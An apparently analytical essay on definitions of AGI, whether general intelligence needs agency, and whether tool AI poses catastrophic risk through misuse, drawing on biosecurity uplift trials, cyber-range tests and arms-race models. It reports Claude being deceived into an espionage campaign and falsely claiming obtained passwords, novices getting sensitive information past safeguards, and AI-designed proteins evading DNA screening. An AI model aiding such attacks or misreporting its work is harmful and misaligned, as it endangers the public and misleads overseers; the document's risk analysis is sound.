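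*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. The ten abilities, each worth 10%, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. A system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage because neither could keep learning from experience.

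Hendrycks and colleagues list planning as part of reasoning and define it as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal. Nothing on their list requires the system to choose the goal. The closest item to initiative is a memory test in which the system must apply a user's preferences over time without a reminder, and that doesn't require the system to have goals of its own. They also exclude profit from their definition. They mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

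Other definitions leave it unclear whether general intelligence requires autonomy. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a definition by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which requires flexible and general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability" comparable to a human's. Resourcefulness might include acting without being asked, or it might only mean finding a clever way to do what one was asked.

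ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes reasoning tests for AI, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the aim. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With software that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person who completed them.

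According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the higher score. ARC Prize, which built the test, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. It explained that the test's games, unlike the real world, have a narrow format, fixed mechanics and definite goals. It didn't say that Astra lacks aims of its own. The test measures "goal-setting" as one of four abilities, but this means using a few rewards to work out what counts as winning, which the game's designer has already decided.

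### An agent made of inputs and outputs

A mathematical definition might seem a way out of all this. Shane Legg, who later co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

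The setting is a repeated cycle in which the agent sends out an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The symbols are as follows:

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule that produces its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is finite.
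- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its rewards over all the environments.

The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts for 1/1024, and one that takes 13 bits counts for an eighth of that. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight to reward agents that use Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler hypotheses.

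Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that no program can compute K in general, for the same reason that no program can always determine whether another program will stop. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises the deeper problem that a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, so one can choose a machine that gives a single environment nearly all the weight. An agent's score would then depend almost entirely on that environment. Legg and Hutter suggested restricting the choice of machine, for example to the one with the fewest states.

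The measure is still useful here because it requires so little of an agent. According to *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), it places no restrictions on the agent's internal workings, so long as the agent can produce output and receive input that includes a reward signal. Formally, the agent π is a mapping from inputs to outputs, so it doesn't have to want the reward. A giant table that listed the right response to every possible history would score as well as a mind that thought of each response.

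The theory is about agents that act, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* contrasts with systems "just passively pondering upon observations", but any output can be an action. Suppose a system answers every question perfectly and does nothing else. Somebody could describe the history of a game to it, ask which move would bring the most reward, play that move, and ask again. The system and this go-between together are a top-scoring agent by Legg and Hutter's measure, and a few lines of code could replace the go-between. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues is more demanding, because a system passes only if it would have adopted a different rule if its actions had different effects. The giant table would fail this test unless the system included whoever wrote the table.

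### Whether intelligence needs agency

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Johnson explains in a University of California news release that they look for increasingly demanding evidence rather than a single test, the way we judge other people. The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They judge that leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that many qualities we associate with human thought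 are not essential to general intelligence.

Everything in the first two tiers is something a system can do on request. If that evidence is enough, an AI can be generally intelligent without starting anything itself. We judge people the same way. A student who solves a hard exam problem has shown intelligence, even though the examiner chose the problem.

The best objection is that exam results are stronger evidence of general intelligence in people than in machines. Somebody who can solve doctoral-level problems can almost always remember yesterday's conversation and finish a month's project, so examiners don't check. An AI can have some of these abilities without the others. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. However, the missing abilities in this case are memory and persistence, and a system could gain both and still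 do nothing until somebody asked.

The best support for the opposite view, that agency is essential, is how people solve hard problems. They set themselves sub-goals, work backwards from the result they want, and change the plan when a step fails. A system that needed a person to supply every sub-goal would be relying partly on that person's intelligence. People who hold this view often dislike calling AGI a technology. Technologies do what their designers built them to do, apart from accidents and side effects, but a fully agentic AGI could form a plan to harm its designers and carry it out.

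This shows that a general intelligence probably has to choose means, but not that it has to choose ends. A system can set itself hundreds of sub-goals to carry out one instruction. Early chatbots also counted against the view, since they seemed quite intelligent but much less agentic, which few theorists had predicted. Defenders can reply that developers soon connected those models to software that let them act, and that commercial pressure will close the gap. They may well be right, but that is a prediction about what companies will build, not evidence that intelligence requires agency. Likewise, agency could make an AI far more dangerous without being part of what makes it intelligent.

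### Three systems without aims

Three hypothetical systems pursue only the goals their users give them. The first answers any question correctly and does nothing else. The second carries out one command, such as booking a flight, and then waits. The third takes an instruction such as "design a cheaper battery and test it" and works alone for a week. Each matches the best human experts at whatever it can do.

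| Definition | Answers questions | Carries out single commands | Carries out week-long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | No, it isn't autonomous | Probably not | Yes, if working alone counts as "highly autonomous" |
| Aguirre's full AGI | No | No, partial AGI at most | Yes, if it covers nearly all tasks and needs no help |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes, with the autonomy of a consultant | Yes, with the autonomy of a consultant | Yes, with the autonomy of an expert or agent |
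| Hendrycks and colleagues | 90% at most if it forgets each question | 90% at most if it forgets each command | Up to 100%, depending on vision, hearing and speed |
| *Universal Intelligence* | No threshold, but a top score if someone turns its answers into actions | No threshold, but a high score if a good command arrives at every step | No threshold, but a high score if the instruction is to earn reward |
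| ARC Prize | Unclear, since having answers differs from learning skills | Depends on how efficiently it learns | Depends on how efficiently it learns |
| Chen and colleagues | Probably yes | Probably yes | Probably yes |

Some of these verdicts are debatable because they apply the definitions to cases their writers did not discuss. The definitions differ most on the question-answering system. It is an AGI under Morris and colleagues' definition but not under OpenAI's or Aguirre's, even if they all agreed on what it can do.

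The week-long system is a harder case for the defender of tools. It can meet even the two definitions that require autonomy, because they require a system to work without supervision, and this one does. Neither clearly requires the system to choose its own goals. So P1, the premise that the system has no ends of its own, doesn't imply that the system isn't AGI. To get that result, the defender needs a definition that requires self-chosen ends, and OpenAI's Charter supplies one only if read in an unusually strong sense.

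### From "not AGI" to "not dangerous"

Suppose the defender finds such a definition, or restricts the claim to question-answering systems. The defender can then say that arguments about catastrophe don't apply to this system, because they concern AGI and this system isn't AGI.

Even if a system without autonomy isn't AGI, it doesn't follow that warnings about AGI don't apply to it. Warnings about petrol vapour don't apply to a diesel car, but warnings about collisions do. The argument needs the premise that every route from AGI to catastrophe depends on the property this system lacks. Some routes do depend on it. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking applies only to systems that plan, though he allows that a question-answering system might be one of them. The newsletter Import AI (2023) also notes that *Levels of AGI* introduces misalignment and concentration of power at the highest level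 of autonomy, which seems to support the argument.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the clearest reason to reject the extra premise. They list several kinds of AI that matter strategically and may arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce new infectious pathogens that could cause a pandemic. "Cyberwarfare AI" can design and carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure such as energy grids. Both definitions describe what a system can do, regardless of who wants it done. They list "Self-Sustaining AI", which can keep itself running indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, separately. A system could therefore be far from AGI by their score and still be capable enough in one field to help somebody cause a catastrophe. Aguirre makes a similar point within his own definition. In one of his examples of what full AGI could do, a crime syndicate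 supplies the motive and the system helps it hack, spy on and blackmail thousands of victims at once.

The defender uses "AGI" in two senses. In "this system isn't AGI", it means a system with autonomy or ends of its own. In "arguments about catastrophe concern AGI", it means any very capable AI, so the claim includes arguments about what people might do with such AI. If AGI means very capable AI in both claims, the first is false of a system that answers any question at expert level. If it means AI with its own ends in both, the second is false, because many arguments about catastrophe concern something else. The same mistake is possible in the other direction. A system that scores 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests would be AGI by their definition, but this alone would not show that it seeks power.

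Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the pessimists of a very similar shift. They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means *general* intelligence (the human kind but more of it) in the first and *instrumental* intelligence (skill at reaching a given goal without questioning it) in the second. The argument is invalid if the word changes meaning between the premises.

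Müller and Cannon then try each meaning in both premises. They argue that a generally intelligent system could reflect on its goals, since humans do. Somebody brought up to count grains of sand could think it over and stop. So if both premises mean general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis needs much better support. If both mean instrumental intelligence, they question the first premise. AlphaGo is already superhuman at Go without threatening anyone, and a chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. They ask how such a system would ever go beyond its frame of reference.

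Müller and Cannon's first objection seems weaker to me than their second. Bostrom's thesis, as they quote it, is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't rule out reflection, and a system might reflect carefully and keep its goal. For reflection to make AI safe, it would have to lead reliably to goals that humans can live with, and people sometimes changing their minds is weak evidence that it would. The second objection was stronger in 2021 than it is now. Astra worked out the rules and aims of games it had never seen, so skill at reaching goals can carry over from one setting to another. Those games had fixed rules, though, and doing well in them is a long way from escaping human control. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a reply to the paper, maintains that the standard argument is "very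 much alive and kicking".

Müller and Cannon challenge only claims about existential risk. They accept that instrumental AI could do "very significant damage if designed or used badly", even without superintelligence. So even if they are right, their argument doesn't show that AI is only a weapon and therefore no catastrophic risk.

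## Deliberate misuse: what a capable tool gives an attacker

P3 holds that deterrence, defence, law and the need for many helpers keep the harms that humans choose in check. The hardest cases for it are individuals and small groups who want to kill very large numbers of people. Some of them expect to die in the attack, so the threat of punishment does little, and the police have a harder time finding them than a government with an arsenal. (States raise other problems, such as nuclear escalation, and so does a controller who wants to rule people rather than kill them.)

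In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as intentional harms, which humans cause with the help of a model that works well. P1 and P2 are true of such an attack, because the system has no goals of its own and a human chooses the harm. Whether tool AI is a catastrophic risk then depends on P3.

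### The catastrophic tools argument

Katja Grace and two colleagues set out the case against P3 in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a 2024 wiki page ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them.
2. AI will markedly speed up the development of such technologies.
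3. AI will markedly widen access to them.
4. So the development of AI poses an existential risk.

The claim that such technologies exist is the easiest to accept. The page's examples are engineered plagues and molecular nanotechnology, with nuclear weapons as the precedent. Dangerous nanotechnology is speculative, but one good example is enough, and few people doubt that someone could make a pathogen worse than the natural ones.

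If AI supplies general intellectual labour, it should also speed up vaccines, detectors and safeguards, as AI Impacts concedes in its list of counterarguments. This weakens the claim about speed, because faster progress is then dangerous only where a weapon arrives well before the defence against it.

Wider access matters most for small groups. One version of the argument is that large projects have always needed many people's labour, which makes a project harder if most people would refuse to join it, and harder still if others would try to stop it. A plan for mass murder has both problems. If AI can do most of the work, a few people could carry out a plan that used to need hundreds, without the "many helpers" in P3 who might refuse or inform the police. The counterargument on the page is that this argument includes no estimate of the effect's size.

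The same is true of the whole argument. More dangerous technologies in more hands will raise the risk, but the premises don't establish whether the increase is large, or why the result would be existential rather than merely terrible. The conclusion of the four-premise argument for tool AI is that there is no catastrophic risk, so showing a catastrophic risk that falls short of existential would be enough to refute it. Even that requires some estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed and how many people it would kill.

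### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

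Bostrom's main illustration begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard couldn't have kept the secret, since warning other physicists would have spread it and students would soon have worked it out. A government could have tried to ban physics or confiscate all the glass, but probably only after a few cities had been destroyed. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, live without electricity under constant surveillance, and face execution for possessing the wrong materials. In his pessimistic version, law and order collapse.

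The thought experiment changes the explanation for the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945. A defender of P3 attributes it to deterrence and law, which may well explain why states have held back. But as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever possessed a nuclear weapon, largely because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the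 death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario illustrates one of several kinds of vulnerability he describes, the kind that concerns small groups. It depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people could build one bulky, low-yield nuclear bomb in a year, terrorism would become much worse, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a biological agent in that time that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. Bostrom points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

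He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. The easy nukes example shows that P3 depends on facts about technology, so it could stop being true without any change in human nature or the law. The example can't show that AI will make P3 false.

### How rare attempts add up

Some invented numbers help here. Suppose that every year ten people have both the intent to carry out a catastrophic attack and access to the materials, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success. Over ten years that makes 100 attempts. With *p* as the chance that one attempt succeeds and *n* as the number of attempts,

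$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^{n}$$

The chance that all 100 fail is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90%, so the chance of at least one success is about 10%. If each person's chance rises to 2%, the chance that all 100 fail drops to about 13%, and the chance of at least one success rises to about 87%. The risk rises in this example because the same ten people a year have become more capable, not because they have become more malicious or acquired anything new.

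More attempts have a similar effect. Twenty people a year at 0.1% each give about an 18% chance over the decade, almost the same as ten people at 0.2%. The formula is exact only if attempts are independent, which real ones wouldn't be. A failed attack might put the police on alert, and a successful one might attract imitators.

AI changes some of these inputs much more than others. It can supply knowledge, plans and troubleshooting, which raise each person's chance of success. It can replace some helpers, which lets more people make a serious attempt. Specialised design software might also make successful attacks deadlier. But software has no obvious effect on how many people want to commit mass murder, and it can't by itself provide a laboratory, restricted materials or practical experience.

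### Biology on the screen

*Uplift* is how much more likely a person is to complete a task with AI help than with the help they would otherwise have. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by AI Impacts, wrote that the few existing studies gave no clear evidence that AI helped malicious actors obtain pathogens more easily than the internet did. Two larger studies appeared in February 2026, and their results seem at first to conflict.

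*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with language models. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long computing task each, either with the models or without. All eight sets of tasks were relevant to biosecurity, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours.

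Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet but no AI had taken four of the tests, and the novices with models beat them on three. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did, which suggests the novices could have gotten more out of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

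All of this work was done on a computer, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether their participants could carry out a laboratory procedure. Someone who picks the right answer about a procedure may still be unable to do it.

### Biology at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest randomised trial of its kind. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off. Everyone worked alone, without instructions, on five tasks that together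 model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce (*P* = .759). People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Even that gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

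This is weaker evidence of no effect than it seems. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range containing 95% of the model's probability) from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and a doubling, but not a tenfold increase. When they divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start and get further more than it helped them finish.

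In the invented example, multiplying each person's chance of success by 1.42 raises the ten-year risk from about 10% to about 13%. The top of the interval, 2.62, would raise it to about 23%. The risk would reach 87% only if AI multiplied each person's chance by 20. These figures apply the result of a student exercise to real attackers, who might be more determined and better trained. Still, they suggest that the models of mid-2025 raised the risk from amateurs only modestly, if at all.

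### Whose fault the failures were

The trial could mean that laboratory work takes skills no chatbot can teach, or that the chatbots of 2025 gave bad advice. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because better models will give better advice.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a task that required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, choose a method for joining them, and join them by hand. A language model should help most with the two choices, because they can be made on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials but only 12 had succeeded, which made a lack of manual skill look like the obstacle.

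Many of the 56 had asked for the right pieces along with several wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both a correct combination and a suitable method in their final attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the manual part was as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that the 2025 models made consequential mistakes that the 2026 models no longer make, and that the 2025 models handled badly written questions much worse. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

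The 41% is probably too high as a forecast for novices in general, because the people who chose correctly despite poor advice may have been more capable and so would also have done better in the lab. Even so, the reanalysis makes the trial weaker as lasting reassurance, because bad advice was at least part of the barrier. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

Newer models still have trouble running a research project. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics experiments up to a point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria depend on what the laboratory actually decided, so a sensible alternative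 may have lost marks. One-sentence hints improved the choices, which suggests that the models already had much of the knowledge they needed. An expert could supply such a hint, but an amateur might not know to.

That fits Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's report on its own safety tests) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders should treat the second finding with some caution, because Anthropic was assessing its own product. The first is easier to believe because it goes against the company's commercial interest. It also shifts attention from lone amateurs to groups that already have money, equipment and trained staff. Neither of the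 February studies tested such groups.

### Attacks made of software

Manual skill is not an obstacle in hacking, because the whole attack takes place on computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report Anthropic published in November 2025, describes the best-documented early case. Anthropic called the attackers GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. The group used Claude against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

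Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while humans stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The operators had told Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive testing. Claude made mistakes, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

In this report's terms, Claude was an instruction-following agent, and the case was clearly misuse because humans chose the targets and the purpose. It matters for P3 because Claude let a few supervisors do work that would otherwise have needed a team of skilled hackers. But a state can hire skilled hackers anyway, so the case shows that AI saves labour for a capable attacker. It doesn't show that an amateur could have done the same.

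The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests what models can do without a skilled operator by having them attack simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to take over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. More capable models have followed.

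The range had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the result applies best to small, poorly protected networks. There are many of these, and an attacker who can run the same software against thousands of them doesn't need a high chance of success against each one, because unlikely attempts add up, as the 100 attempts do in the invented example.

Hacking is less clearly a route to catastrophe. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to "take over" the internet through a network of infected machines, and might cause billions of dollars in damage. Some experts told the paper that taking over so fragmented a network was far-fetched. Even damage on that scale would fall far short of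 the collapse of major institutions. Attacks on electricity, water or transport could kill people, but to cause harm on the scale of a civilisation they would have to disable many systems at once and keep them disabled while engineers tried to repair them. Biology is the more worrying route for a small group because a pathogen, once released, spreads without further work.

### Skill, materials and defenders

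Many biologists think the uplift studies, and the worries behind them, underrate *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. According to Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, biologists learn more like plumbers and surgeons than like other scientists, by watching somebody experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision. A protocol written in one laboratory also needs adapting to another's equipment and conditions. Language models have made instructions easier to find, but on this view the main difficulty has always been learning to carry them out.

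In SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a writer who spent 16 years as a research biologist replies that scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports each side. They had expected growing cells to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, because it takes sterile technique and an eye for whether the cells are healthy, but more than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so video seems to convey some of what text can't. But far more people failed the remaining core tasks than the experts had predicted. An attacker gains little from mastering the easy steps, because a project fails at its hardest one.

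Access to materials is a separate obstacle, and the trial didn't test it. Participants were given a working laboratory and a stocked inventory to order from. Hong and colleagues warn that the results don't show that participants could have set up a working laboratory or completed a whole project. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) identifies turning a digital design into a working physical protein as the largest barrier.

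AI can't produce materials, but it can affect the controls on them. Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences. In the Paraphrase Project, a team led by Microsoft scientist Eric Horvitz showed that AI could help design candidate toxic proteins that got past this screening. The team treated the gap as security researchers treat a software flaw, and their work led to a stronger screening system, but an attacker who found the same gap could have exploited it. The controls depend partly on policy, so governments could strengthen them. Bostrom suggests leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a machine.

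The most optimistic objection is that defenders have the same tools. Rosetta Commons reports that many researchers expect biological AI to be a net benefit for biodefence, because it can speed up work on antitoxins and other countermeasures. Defenders also have more money and can work in the open. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. AI companies can also refuse to help attackers. In September 2026, according to Gulf News, Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with research to make the chikungunya virus more harmful. But it is hard for a company to tell attackers from defenders, because such research can also serve vaccine development.

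But attackers may still have an advantage when defenders have equally capable tools. Defenders who design a vaccine have to test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people, while a contagious pathogen spreads on its own. They also have to notice the attack. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND exercise on an AI-assisted virus, in which the capabilities proposed for governments included better biological surveillance, early warning and intelligence on who was acquiring the means of attack. Governments would need these in place before the outbreak. According to the Hindustan Times, RAND also warns that no single safeguard is enough, and recommends combining limits on access, screening of ingredients, detection of misuse, and deterrence.

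P3 therefore has real support, but much of it comes from the difficulty of the work and from controls that people must maintain. AI has already reduced the intellectual difficulty, at least on computer-based tasks, but has reduced the physical difficulty less so far. A defender of P3 can reasonably say that a chatbot does not yet enable a novice to commit mass murder, but one underpowered trial is not enough to extend that claim to later models or to trained people with laboratories.

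### From mass casualties to extinction

Even a successful attack on this scale would be very unlikely to kill everyone. RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) is the most detailed attempt to work out how AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team hypothesized that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. They considered only whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

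The world's nuclear warheads are too few to target everyone and couldn't irradiate all its farmland. Some people would probably also survive the nuclear winter that followed their use.

Pathogens were a plausible extinction threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species. Vermeer's team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality. Even then, the attacker would have to reach communities that isolated themselves once they understood what was happening.

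Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. Industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could make the planet uninhabitable. But somebody would have to manufacture hundreds of megatons of them while evading international monitoring, so this route, like the other two, couldn't happen by accident.

Vermeer's team concluded that AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade humans to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it. Tool AI has no objective of its own, but a controller could supply one. A human attacker might also do the persuading and gain control of the equipment. Operating without people is much harder for a tool, because the survivors of a first attack would be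 scattered, and a system that waits for instructions stops when the people giving them die. An instruction-following agent could continue if it had been told to kill the survivors, but it would also need machines that could power and repair themselves in a ruined world.

A catastrophe short of extinction would take much less than that. According to The Sociable's summary of RAND's report, AI could still cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. In the report's bioweapon scenario, according to Gulf News, humans oversaw and carried out the attack. A pathogen that killed 15% of the world's population would cause about 1.2 billion deaths, without anyone having to find and kill the survivors.

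## Arms races and war between states

P3, the premise that existing restraints keep deliberate harm in check, looks strongest when the attacker is a government. A government has cities to lose and usually wants to survive, so the threat of retaliation restrains it.

AI could weaken that restraint in two ways. States and companies competing to build the most capable system may skip precautions or attack each other's projects to avoid losing. Once armies have such systems, using them could make war more likely or harder to stop. A treaty or safeguard that reduces one of these dangers may not reduce the other.

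### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to describe a race between several teams to build AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

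Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a number μ equally likely. When μ is large, capability decides the race, but when μ is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

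Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is the one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all *n* teams have chosen the same *s*, and one considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, because the AI succeeds with probability *s* and a success of its own is worth *e* more than a rival's. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

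$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If μ is at least as large as *en*, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. The paper presents its results as formulas and graphs, with separate formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For the numbers of teams and levels of enmity in the graphs, the formulas give these risks of disaster at μ = 1:

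| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

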